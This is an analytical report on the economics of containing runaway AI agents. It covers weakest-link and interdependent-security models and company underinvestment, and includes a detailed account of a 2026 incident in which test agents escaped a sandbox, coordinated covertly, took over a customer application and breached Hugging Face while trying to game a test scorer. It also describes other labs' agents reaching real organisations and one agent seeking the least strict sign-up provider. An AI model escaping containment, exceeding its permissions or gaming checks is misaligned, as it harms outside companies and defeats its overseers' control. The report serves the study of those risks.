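In Kovenock and Roberson's formulas, the agent succeeds more often when each layer contains more companies. With three layers of ten companies, and equal stakes and costs for both sides, the companies make no effort 70 per cent of the time and the agent succeeds 85 per cent of the time. To close a layer, the companies must outspend the agent at all ten at once, which is seldom worth the money. With two companies in each layer, the agent succeeds only a third of the time. These figures assume that one planner directs all the companies. Real companies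 decide separately and would probably spend even less.

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide limited budgets among several battlefields. In one of the problems it describes, a defender must secure every point along at least one path through a network, an objective the paper calls "best-shot of weakest-link". Containment has the same structure, and each layer corresponds to a path.

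They also show that, within a single layer, a defender that must hold n points does as well as it would in an ordinary contest against an attacker with n times the budget. Ten banks that together have the same budget as the agent would keep it out only 5 per cent of the time. To keep it out 90 per cent of the time, they would together need 50 times its budget, whereas two banks would need 10 times.

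How many companies the agent tries depends on how much luck matters. Kovenock and Roberson's finding that the attacker makes a single attempt per layer relies on the larger force always winning. They cite work by Clark and Konrad in which luck matters more and the attacker does best by attacking every target. They also report an experiment they ran with Sheremeta on a single weakest-link network. When the larger force always won, attackers attacked only one target more than 80 per cent of the time. When luck mattered more, they still did so almost 45 per cent of the time, although the theory predicted attacks on every target.

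Applying to ten cloud providers probably takes an agent little more effort than applying to one, so it is reasonable to assume the agent will try them all unless failed attempts give it away. If the first company to turn the agent away could warn all the others in time, and they all acted on the warning, the agent would get only one attempt in each layer. With q = 10 per cent, its chance of success would fall from 27.6 to 0.1 per cent.

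With so few attempts, an agent benefits greatly from knowing which company is weakest. In the layer with nine banks at 1 per cent and one at 50 per cent, an agent that picks a bank at random gets through 5.9 per cent of the time, while one that knows which bank is weakest gets through 50 per cent of the time. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Secure or Insure?*, study a "weakest-target" game in which the attacker always hits the least protected party and leaves the rest unharmed. Under almost all the conditions they examine, the players spend more than is best for the group, because each tries to be slightly better protected than the weakest. Companies have less reason to compete this way against a runaway agent, because the harm it does may also reach those that blocked it.

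### The objection that secure systems are not chains

In *The Weakest Link Fallacy*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. He argues that well-designed systems have redundant protections and can withstand a failure, as a plane can land after losing an engine. A burglar who breaks a weak lock still has to deal with the alarm. An attacker who gets through a company's firewall may still face network monitoring and antivirus software.

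Hoepman is right about protection across layers. An agent that fools a bank may still fail to rent a server, and the 4.1 per cent example depends on this kind of backup. His argument also applies within one company, where a team can put monitoring behind a sandbox and make sure the two don't share a flaw.

It works less well for companies in the same layer. An agent that can use a lax bank never has to go near a strict one, so the strict bank doesn't serve as a backup. Also, no one has designed the labs, clouds, identity providers and banks as a single system, the way an engineer designs a plane.

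Another of Hoepman's examples shows what the missing design would need. An electronic payment system can't always stop someone from tampering with a card, but it can detect the fraud in its records and send every card reader a blacklist with the card's number, so the fraud can't go on for long. A list of runaway agents' accounts would work the same way only if the agents couldn't simply open new accounts and every relevant company checked the list, since any company that didn't would again be the weakest link.

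### Agents that can skip a layer

A closed layer stops only the agents that need to pass through it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) supports this with tests of attacks on agents that work across organisations. As researchers added four kinds of check in turn, the share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent, although they inferred some results from how the checks work instead of measuring them. Identity checks raised the share of external attacks stopped from 20 to 100 per cent. None of the four checks targeted attacks involving a trusted agent that had been compromised, and the system stopped only 67 per cent of these attacks even with all four in place.

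In the layer formula, skipping a layer removes that layer's factor from the product. An agent that runs on stolen computing power and has nothing to buy doesn't need a bank, so with q = 10 per cent at the remaining companies, its chance of success is 0.651², or 42.4 per cent. If the banks cut their q to 1 per cent, an agent that needs a bank would have a 4.1 per cent chance, but this agent's chance would stay at 42.4 per cent.

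Theft also enlarges the computing layer to include anyone with a poorly secured server. If the agent is almost certain to find one such server, only the identity layer can still stop it, and its chance of success approaches 65 per cent. An agent that also needs no new accounts faces no further layers once it is out of the lab.

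## AI labs as the first barrier: the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and were supposed to stay in a sandbox without internet access. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran inside the test environment. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the intrusion.

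Much of what the public knows comes from OpenAI. The research groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. The record of the earlier warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI's account.

### The warnings and the decision to resume

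OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several occasions when the company could have stopped the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents going online without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue.

On July 5, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the internal service that hosted the message board. They took the service offline, blocked the route they had found and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although other staff had seen it weeks before.

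By July 9, agents had taken over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and they later used the application as a base for attacking Hugging Face. On July 10, they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible. Between July 11 and 13, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to break in.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

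On July 19, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems led to a new investigation. The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on July 21.

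### What each company could have prevented and what it lost

OpenAI had the best chance of preventing the intrusion. It already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it improved its monitoring. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and on June 27 nobody stopped the test. OpenAI was also a victim, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, stored in its systems.

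In Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026), Modal says that a customer's application had let anyone on the internet run code in it, and that the agents never compromised Modal's own platform. The customer could have required a login, and Modal could perhaps have looked for customers' applications that were open in this way.

In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used accounts on four other services during the incident and that it was notifying the services' owners. It did not name the services. The agents had used one account to store credentials and attack files, but OpenAI found no evidence of harm to that service beyond the account.

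Hugging Face could have fixed the flaws in its systems and searched its public datasets for exposed credentials. The agents found the 14 exposed credentials in one of those datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

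The available cost figures mostly concern OpenAI. The company spent 3 million GPU hours on its investigation (a GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour). *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates of $4 million to $15 million for this computing time, though OpenAI may have diverted some of it from research it had already budgeted for. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, and its new controls add about 20 per cent to the computing needs of parts of training, as Fortune (2026) reported in August. OpenAI said that the controls were not a direct reaction to this incident alone, so their full cost should not be attributed to it.

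Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records and provide $100 million worth of computing power instead of suing, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The computing power was meant to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences, so the sum is not an estimate of the damage. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request by July 30. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia was buying Hugging Face for $13 billion. The intrusion evidently did not ruin the company, but the purchase price does not show how much damage the intrusion did.

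### How the three rules apply

OpenAI had deliberately removed several of its usual protections to measure everything the models could do, which left the sandbox as almost the only barrier containing the agents. OpenAI later found that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Prevention at the lab was close to a best-shot problem, since either a sound sandbox or well-behaved agents might have been enough, but OpenAI had neither.

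Outside the lab, Modal's customer was the weakest link. The customer had little reason to consider Hugging Face's safety when deciding whether to require a login. Banks had no chance to help contain the agents because, according to OpenAI, the agents relied on free services and other people's accounts.

Detection worked as a best-shot good for Hugging Face, which stopped the attack on its own servers while OpenAI was still unaware of it. But this did not stop the agents at their source, and on July 19, three days after Hugging Face's public warning, they gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems. Hugging Face could not name the lab responsible in its warning, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents from the description. If the two companies had compared records on July 17, the name of OpenAI's server might have revealed the connection sooner.

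Other labs' safeguards also made it harder for Hugging Face to investigate the attack, though they may well prevent other attacks. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

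### Similar incidents at other labs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. That is only about one run in 23,500, but at that rate a lab that runs this many tests can still expect some break-ins.

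The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that tests models' hacking abilities. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had also switched off the monitoring and misuse filters it normally provides, although the models kept their safety training. Google, Meta and OpenAI have since disclosed incidents in Irregular's tests too.

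| Lab | Organisations breached | How agents reached the internet | When the lab disclosed or confirmed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face case | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | Unknown software flaws | July 21 |
| Anthropic | Three | Connection left open in Irregular's tests | July 30 |
| Meta | One | Connection left open in Irregular's tests | Early August |
| Google | Three | Connection left open in Irregular's tests | September 18 |

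The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta as blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular. OpenAI reported a separate incident with the same cause, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that the fictional company Google's model was meant to attack had the same name as a real one. The model stopped when it recognised that it had reached real companies. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the labs had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. Each side could therefore have assumed the other had checked the connection.

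These labs shared a tester, so their incidents are an example of one supplier causing several companies to fail together. They are not independent evidence that each lab had weak controls of its own. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem. In the tests that left accounts behind, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI says that both choices had been common practice.

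One of Anthropic's cases shows how an agent can look for the least strict company in a layer. The model, Mythos 5, tried to open an account with a public software library, which required an email address. Stricter email services required a phone number, and the model tried and failed to find money to pay for one. This requirement did not stop the model, because it then found a free email provider that let it sign up. It opened the library account and published harmful code. The library's automatic checks removed the code after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

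Hugging Face's quick detection may also be unusual. Anthropic contacted two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A lab therefore cannot count on a best-shot defence from the victims.

Disclosure helped other labs find their own failures. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and identified all three incidents by the following day. Irregular says it notified the labs in late July, but Google confirmed its May incidents only in September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping them quiet for months. Google did contact the affected organisations, but other companies could not learn from the incidents until they became public.

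### A warning shot or a management failure?

OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot" and says it shows that highly capable agents without proper safeguards can now get around technical controls, work together without permission and take dangerous actions that nobody ordered. METR and Redwood identified about 1,200 agents that had used the message board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers. They spent most of their effort trying to make the automatic scorer accept those answers as legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, but OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

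Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that the incident was a set of ordinary operational failures. They object to the words "rogue" and "misaligned" because these draw attention to the model and away from the people who set its goals and limits. They warn that official investigators who use these words could help OpenAI build its defence. They trace 64 days of decisions, from the first internal sighting on May 26 to July 29, when OpenAI found one last version of the research model still running.

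They overstate parts of their case. OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym tests by July 20, so it did not let them continue through the last nine of the 64 days. They also say that the tests allowed agents to access the open web, whereas OpenAI says that ExploitGym gave the agents no direct access and that they had to break through its controls. They claim that nothing suggests the agents were uncontrollable, but the agents could still be hard to control, since they found flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

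Nguyen and her co-authors have the stronger argument about the decisions. Better models made the escape possible, but people chose to leave monitoring off, keep the test running after the June alert and resume it in July. "Rogue" is a reasonable word for agents acting outside their instructions if it does not imply that nobody could have stopped them. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of model alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). The open internet connection supports that description, even though the description is convenient for a company selling the models.

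### What one incident can show about underinvestment

A company underinvests in containment if it omits a precaution that would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, including harm to others. An intrusion alone does not prove underinvestment, because even the right amount of protection sometimes fails. The case against OpenAI is stronger because it had suitable monitoring, had received warnings and could have delayed the July tests.

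It is harder to tell whether OpenAI neglected the harm to others or misjudged the danger to itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying the tests would have cost OpenAI $2 million, while an intrusion would cost it $10 million and other companies $30 million. If the chance of an intrusion was 10 per cent, a delay would prevent an expected loss of $1 million for OpenAI and $4 million for all the companies together, including OpenAI. OpenAI would go ahead with the tests, even though a delay would be better for the companies as a whole. If the chance was 30 per cent, a delay would prevent an expected loss of $3 million for OpenAI alone, so it should have waited for its own sake. It would still go ahead if it mistakenly believed that the chance was 10 per cent.

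Both explanations fit what happened. Hugging Face bore costs that OpenAI had not agreed to cover by the end of July, which is an externality. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, and the leaders who responded on July 5 lacked information that their colleagues had. Making OpenAI pay for harm to others would address the first problem. It would help with the second only if it also led the company to learn more about what its agents were doing.

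## Why companies spend too little on protecting others

The Hugging Face intrusion harmed OpenAI and several other companies, but OpenAI alone decided how carefully to run the tests. The other companies likewise choose their own precautions. Each company's risk therefore depends on others' precautions as well as its own, which economists call interdependent security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) models this with airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still loads bags from other airlines, usually without checking them again. In 1988, a bomb travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, changing planes at both airports without inspection, and destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie.

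### Two companies that can harm each other

Two identical companies each decide whether to buy a precaution that costs c. A company without it has a chance p of causing itself a loss L and a chance q of causing the other company the same loss. The precaution removes both of these risks, but its buyer can still suffer a loss if the other company doesn't buy it. A company that has already suffered the loss, such as an airline whose plane has been destroyed, loses nothing more from a second failure.

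A company's expected cost is then:

- c if both companies invest
- c + qL if it invests and its partner doesn't
- pL if its partner invests and it doesn't
- pL + (1 − p)qL if neither invests

If the partner invests, the company should invest when c < pL. If the partner doesn't, the company should invest when c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL, which simplifies to

c < pL(1 − q)

This condition is stricter because the partner will cause the loss anyway with probability q, in which case the precaution is wasted.

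Suppose L is 1,000 and p and q are both 0.2. The precaution is worth 200 to a company with a careful partner and 160 to one with a careless partner. The table shows expected costs at two prices.

| Who invests | Precaution costs 180 | Precaution costs 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 180 each | 250 each |
| Only one | 380 for the investor, 200 for the other | 450 for the investor, 200 for the other |
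| Neither | 360 each | 360 each |

At a price of 180, there are two equilibria, one where both companies invest and one where neither does. If both invest, either would raise its cost from 180 to 200 by stopping. If neither invests, either would raise its cost from 360 to 380 by starting. Both equilibria exist at any price between 160 and 200.

If the precaution costs 250, neither company invests, whatever the other does, although each would be 110 better off if both invested. The same is true at any price between 200 and 360. The precaution is worth at most 200 to the company that pays for it, and that company ignores the benefit to its partner, which is 160 if the partner has not invested and 200 if it has.

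For AI agents, p is the chance that a company's own agent gets loose and harms the company, and q is the chance that it harms the partner. The model suits labs and other businesses that run agents. It suits banks less well, because a bank's account checks can also stop agents from elsewhere. Kunreuther and Heal mention one airline in a similar position, El Al, which screened the bags that other airlines transferred to it.

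### How a few companies can tip the rest

Tipping is a change by a few companies that makes it worthwhile for all the rest to follow. At a price of 180, if one company firmly commits to investing, the other will invest too.

In larger groups, tipping depends on how the danger spreads. Kunreuther and Heal assume that a dangerous bag transfers only once, to one of the other airlines. If none of the other n − 1 airlines screens its bags, they impose an expected loss on a careful airline of

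{1 − [1 − q/(n − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹} · L

In the example, the figure is 200 with two airlines and falls towards 181 as the number of airlines grows. A computer virus is worse, because it can spread from one machine to all the others. Kunreuther and Heal point out that the incentive to protect one machine then approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. An AI agent that can copy itself, or try many companies in turn, is more like the virus than the bag in the airline example.

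Suppose each unprotected company has a separate chance q of harming each of the others. A company with k unprotected partners should invest if c < pL(1 − q)ᵏ. With the same numbers as before, the precaution is worth 200 to a company with no unprotected partners, 160 with one, 128 with two and 102 with three.

Four such companies could be stuck with no protection if the precaution cost 150. If one of them invested, the precaution would be worth 128 to each of the others, which is less than it costs. But if two invested, it would be worth 160 to each of the remaining two, so they would invest too. The first two would then have no reason to stop, because the precaution is worth 200 to a company when the other three have all invested. Each company's expected cost would fall from 590 to 150.

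A more general 2004 paper by Heal and Kunreuther with the same main title, *Interdependent Security*, finds that the smallest group able to tip the rest into taking a precaution is also the cheapest. But tipping fails if the precaution costs more than 200, because each company would then drop it even if all the others kept it.

Tipping matters less when losses are rare and there are few companies. With p and q both at 1 per cent, two companies have two equilibria only if the precaution's price is between 9.9 and 10. At prices from 10 to 19.9, neither invests, although both would gain if both did. In this case, nearly all of the underinvestment comes from companies ignoring harm to others, and expecting others to invest wouldn't fix that. Expectations matter again when many small risks add up. A company with 100 unprotected partners, each with a 1 per cent chance of harming it, would value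 the precaution at 3.7, compared with 10 if they were all protected.

### Protecting oneself instead, or waiting

A company can often reduce its own losses without making anyone else safer. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) distinguishes protection from self-insurance. Protection, such as a firewall, makes an attack less likely to succeed and contributes to the whole group's security. Self-insurance, such as a backup, only reduces the owner's loss when an attack succeeds.

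Suppose an unprotected company expects to lose 100, full protection costs 40 and a complete backup costs 60. Protection follows the weakest-link rule, so it works only if every company buys it. The best outcome is for every company to pay 40 for protection. But suppose a company thinks each of its partners has a 5 per cent chance of failing to protect itself. With four partners, the expected cost of protection, including losses if a partner fails to protect itself, is 58.5, slightly less than the cost of a backup. With five partners, it rises to 62.6, so the company buys the backup instead, which makes protection useless for the others.

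Grossklags and colleagues find that in a large group, even a slight rumour that one member may stop protecting itself can lead everyone to switch to self-insurance, such as backups. The group also cannot reach full protection if backups are cheaper than protection for even one company. Under the summation rule, each of N companies gets only 1/N of the benefit of its own effort. If protection costs each of ten companies 40, it is worth buying only when each company's expected loss is above 400.

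These predictions assume that players work out their best choices. *Predicted and Observed User Behavior in the Weakest-Link Security Game*, by Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, reports a pilot laboratory study in which participants experimented somewhat and rarely converged, so real companies may not settle into these equilibria either.

Self-insurance can be the efficient choice when everyone at risk can buy it, but it is a poor substitute for containment. A company with good backups may restore its own files within hours while the agent keeps using the company's servers or credentials to attack others.

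Companies have a reason to put off fixing weaknesses when they don't know which ones attackers will use. Suppose a company has ten weaknesses that would each cost $1 million to fix. Only one is worth attacking, but the company doesn't know which. Fixing all ten would cost $10 million. If an attack would cost the company $3 million, waiting for the attack and then fixing the weakness the attacker used would cost it only $4 million in total. If the attack also cost other companies $10 million, waiting would cost everyone together $14 million, and fixing all ten in advance would be cheaper.

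Waiting until after an attack to invest in security can be reasonable, because a company then knows which precautions are worth buying. Sharing what it learned would let other companies avoid the same attack. But when a company decides how long to wait, it considers only its own losses.

### Pushing the danger elsewhere

Displacement happens when an attacker or agent moves from a well-protected company to a less protected one. After British banks introduced chip checks in shops and cash machines, for example, criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money from foreign machines that lacked the checks. Fraud on purchases made without the physical card also rose much more than forecast.

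Displacement, in which one company's protection diverts attacks to another, can make companies spend too much. In Grossklags and colleagues' weakest-target game, only the least protected company suffers. Suppose there are ten companies, the victim's expected loss is 100, and self-insurance is too expensive to be worth buying. In the equilibrium given by their formulas, each company spends 90 on average and has a one-in-ten chance of being the victim. The group spends 900 on protection and still loses 100, because nearly all the spending only determines which company is the victim. The group would be better off if one company left itself open and the others spent almost nothing.

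The waste depends on the attacker always succeeding against at least one company. In another version of the game, full protection stops even an attack on the weakest company. If full protection costs no more than self-insurance, all the companies buy it in equilibrium and none is harmed.

Displacement can also make companies spend too little on precautions that would stop an attacker altogether. Kunreuther and Heal cite work by Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. A visible alarm mainly gives a thief a reason to choose another car. Because thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, it benefits other car owners too, and people buy too little of it.

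A bank that discovers a runaway agent could quietly close the agent's account, which protects the bank but leaves the agent free to try elsewhere. Or it could preserve the evidence, trace the operator and warn other companies. The bank would pay for this work, but most of the benefit would go to others. Companies may therefore spend too much on turning agents away and too little on stopping them, so a large security budget is weak evidence that a company is protecting others.

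An attacker may also switch methods instead of victims. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker who divides effort between a method the defender can detect and one it can't. In their example, as the defender raises spending on detection from zero to four units, the undetectable method's share of the attacker's effort rises from 14 to 99.8 per cent, and the harm it causes more than doubles. The numbers are illustrative, and the result assumes that no spending can make the second method detectable.

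### Three models of AI agents from 2026

Nagaraj and Lee also prove an underinvestment theorem for institutions linked in a network. Each institution chooses how much to spend on prevention, and each further unit costs more than the last. A compromise at one institution can spread to others along the links, with a strength t for one link, t² for a path of two links, and so on. The gap between the best level of prevention for the group and the level that an institution chooses for itself is

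(w · λ₀ / κ) · (the institution's reach to others)

Here w is the loss from a compromise, λ₀ is the underlying rate of compromises and κ measures how quickly the cost of prevention rises. An institution's reach is the combined strength of all paths from it to every other institution.

Suppose ten companies rely on an identity provider, each link has a strength of 0.1, and compromises spread no further. The provider's reach is then 1, and the best level of prevention for the group is twice what the provider would choose. If nothing can spread from a company, the level it would choose for itself is also the best for the group.

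Nagaraj and Lee simulated 200 firms with an average of six outgoing links each. The average reach was 2.47, of which direct links accounted for only 0.72, so a company that considered only its immediate partners would miss most of the harm it could do. Requiring every firm to take the level of prevention that is best for the group reduced expected harm by 39.1 per cent. The parameters are illustrative, so these figures are not forecasts for real firms.

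Nagaraj and Lee stress that tipping cannot help in their model, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. Their model differs from Kunreuther and Heal's because losses add up, so preventing one loss is worth just as much to a firm that may suffer others. Under this assumption, each company in the two-company example would invest at any price below 200, whatever its partner did. The assumption suits a bank that loses money to one fraud after another. Kunreuther and Heal's assumption is better for a disaster that would ruin the company the first time it happened, and tipping is more likely to work there.

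Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, lets a company choose both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment gives attackers more ways in, and a breach then does more damage. If a breach with probability p costs the company L and costs others e times as much, the total expected harm is

(1 + e) · p · L

The company considers only its own expected loss from a breach, p · L. When λθ is above 1, it spends √(λθ) − 1 on security per unit of deployment, where λ measures how costly breaches are to the company and θ is the AI's capability. The best amount for society is √((1 + e)λθ) − 1, where e is the harm to others as a multiple of the company's own loss.

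In Choi's illustration for financial services, a breach costs others as much as it costs the company (e = 1). The company deploys 1.84 units of AI and spends 1.07 on security, but by Choi's formulas, the best outcome for society would be 0.53 units of AI and 0.65 of security spending. The company therefore spends more on security in total than is best for society, but only 0.58 per unit of AI instead of 1.24. From society's point of view, its main mistake is deploying too much AI for the protection it buys.

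Choi assumes that companies give more capable AI broader access to their data and systems. The effect would be weaker if companies restricted this access. Choi bases the relative cost of breaches in each industry on IBM figures, but the values of e are illustrative. Choi also notes that no existing dataset records how much authority companies give AI systems at different levels of capability.

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), the danger comes from the companies' own agents. Each agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. The agent values both the company's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely they are to cause a shared loss that destroys part of the whole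 economy's output.

Market prices partly limit how much effort agents divert from useful work. Workers and AI make each other more productive, so when agents do less useful work, companies want fewer workers and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to return to it. The risk of a common loss weakens this effect, because such a loss would reduce profits but not the agents' scores. The economy can therefore have two equilibria, one with little diversion and one with a lot.

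Each investor in Pinter's model treats the common risk as given, although their combined investments increase it. In a single-sector economy, under Pinter's conditions, investors build too much AI capacity, and moving a little of the money into checking the agents can make people better off. The result is less clear with two sectors. In one example, expanding AI in one sector makes the other sector's product scarcer and more valuable, so agents there do more useful work and total diversion falls. In that case, the market invests too little in AI in the first sector.

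Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium with relatively little diversion. This exercise is exploratory and doesn't measure how agents behave. Prices also restrain agents only if they value their company's profit, so they offer little protection against an agent that has left its company and no longer values that profit.

In all three models, companies ignore harm to others, but this doesn't always lead them to buy too little. Nagaraj and Lee find too little prevention, Choi finds too much deployment for the amount of security, and Pinter finds that companies can invest too much or too little in AI, depending on the sector.

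### How large the harm to others can be

The best measurement of such harm comes from NotPetya, malware that spread from Ukraine in June 2017 through updates to accounting software. It destroyed data at multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) followed the profits of the victims' customers. They estimate that the customers' losses were about four times those of the companies the malware hit directly. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers suffered more.

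In Choi's terms, this would make e about 4, so the company would consider only a fifth of the expected harm when choosing its precautions. The highest value of e in Choi's industry illustrations is 1.5.

NotPetya was exceptionally destructive, so the ratio may be much lower for an ordinary breach. Some of the customers' lost profits may have gone to their competitors, which would make the loss to society smaller than the loss to the customers. The customers suffered because their suppliers couldn't deliver, whereas a runaway agent might harm other companies by breaking into them. The study is good evidence that harm to others can exceed harm to the first victim, but it can't provide a value of e for AI agents.

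Some evidence also suggests that companies give agents too much freedom. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary and 79 per cent reported that agents created access routes that were hard to monitor. These figures are consistent with the models, but they could also be explained by companies misjudging the danger to themselves.

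### Which company has the widest gap

A reasonable way to compare the four kinds of company is by how much harm an incident does to others relative to the company itself. The higher this ratio, the larger the share of a precaution's benefit the company ignores. No one has measured the ratio for AI agents, so the ranking below rests on argument. It starts with the highest ratio and assumes an ordinary incident, not a catastrophe.

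| Company | Likely loss to the company | Likely loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Some reputation and a few customers | Harm at every service that trusts the false or stolen credential |
| Cloud provider | Little, if the agent pays its bills | Harm from attacks that the agent runs on rented servers |
| Bank | Fraud losses and possible fines | Harm from whatever the agent buys |
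| Lab | Secrets, research time and reputation | Harm at every company that the agent reaches |

The identity provider ranks first because one mistake can give an agent access to many other companies, while the provider itself may lose little. Its rank is uncertain. Customers choose an identity provider because they trust it, so a serious public failure could put it out of business. If its managers expect that, they will be much more careful than the ranking implies.

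A cloud provider may profit from a runaway agent that rents its servers. A bank can also earn fees from such an agent, but it often bears some of the loss when payments are fraudulent, and regulators already require it to check its customers. The gap between the company's interest in stopping such agents and the public's is therefore probably wider for the cloud provider.

The lab comes last because an escape can damage its own systems and interrupt its research, as OpenAI found. In the four-firm example, it also has more than half of the total stake. But a firm with a low ratio can still ignore a large amount of harm. If an escape would cost a lab $100 million and others $200 million, the lab ignores $200 million of harm. An identity provider that would lose $1 million and cost others $20 million has a higher ratio but ignores only $20 million.

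In a catastrophe, the lab could also have the highest ratio of harm to others to its own losses, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit. The lab's precautions could also prevent a wider range of harm than any other company's, since the agent starts there.

Testing the ranking would require records of many incidents, including which companies' precautions failed, what each of those companies lost and what everyone else lost. The published costs of the July intrusion mostly concern OpenAI, so even that well-documented case doesn't give a reliable ratio between the two kinds of loss. Researchers would also need to know how much access companies give their agents and, to estimate how far a failure could spread, which services rely on one another.

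Researchers could also test whether companies neglect others or misjudge the danger. They could compare two precautions that cost about the same and prevent about the same total harm, one mainly protecting the company that buys it and the other mainly protecting outsiders. Companies that buy only the one that protects themselves are probably ignoring harm to others, while companies that skip both are probably underestimating the danger to themselves.

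## Cloud and network providers: evidence from botnets, spoofed traffic and customer checks

Harmful software needs computers to run on and networks to carry its traffic. A hosting company, which rents out servers, can investigate complaints about a customer and shut down the customer's server. An internet provider can warn customers whose computers carry malicious software, or disconnect them until they remove it. These precautions take staff and equipment, and a customer who loses service may complain or leave. Most of the people they protect are other companies' customers, who pay nothing towards them. Cases of forged traffic, infected home computers and criminal hosting show how providers behave under these incentives.

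### A filter that protects other networks

Every packet on the internet carries a source address, which the recipient uses to reply. Spoofing means putting a false address there. An attacker can send small requests to many servers with a victim's address as the source, and the servers then flood the victim with much larger replies.

A network can stop its customers from sending packets with forged source addresses by using source address validation, a filter that drops outgoing packets whose source addresses don't belong to the network. The filter doesn't protect that network from attacks launched elsewhere. *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020) says that the operator bears the cost while the benefits go to the rest of the internet.

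The Spoofer project has measured the use of this filter since 2005. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with false source addresses to the project's servers, and any packet that arrives has got past every filter on its route. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, analysed the results. In the year to August 2019, 25.2 per cent of the networks tested let spoofed packets out from at least part of their address space. (This and the following figures are for IPv4, the older of the internet's two address systems.)

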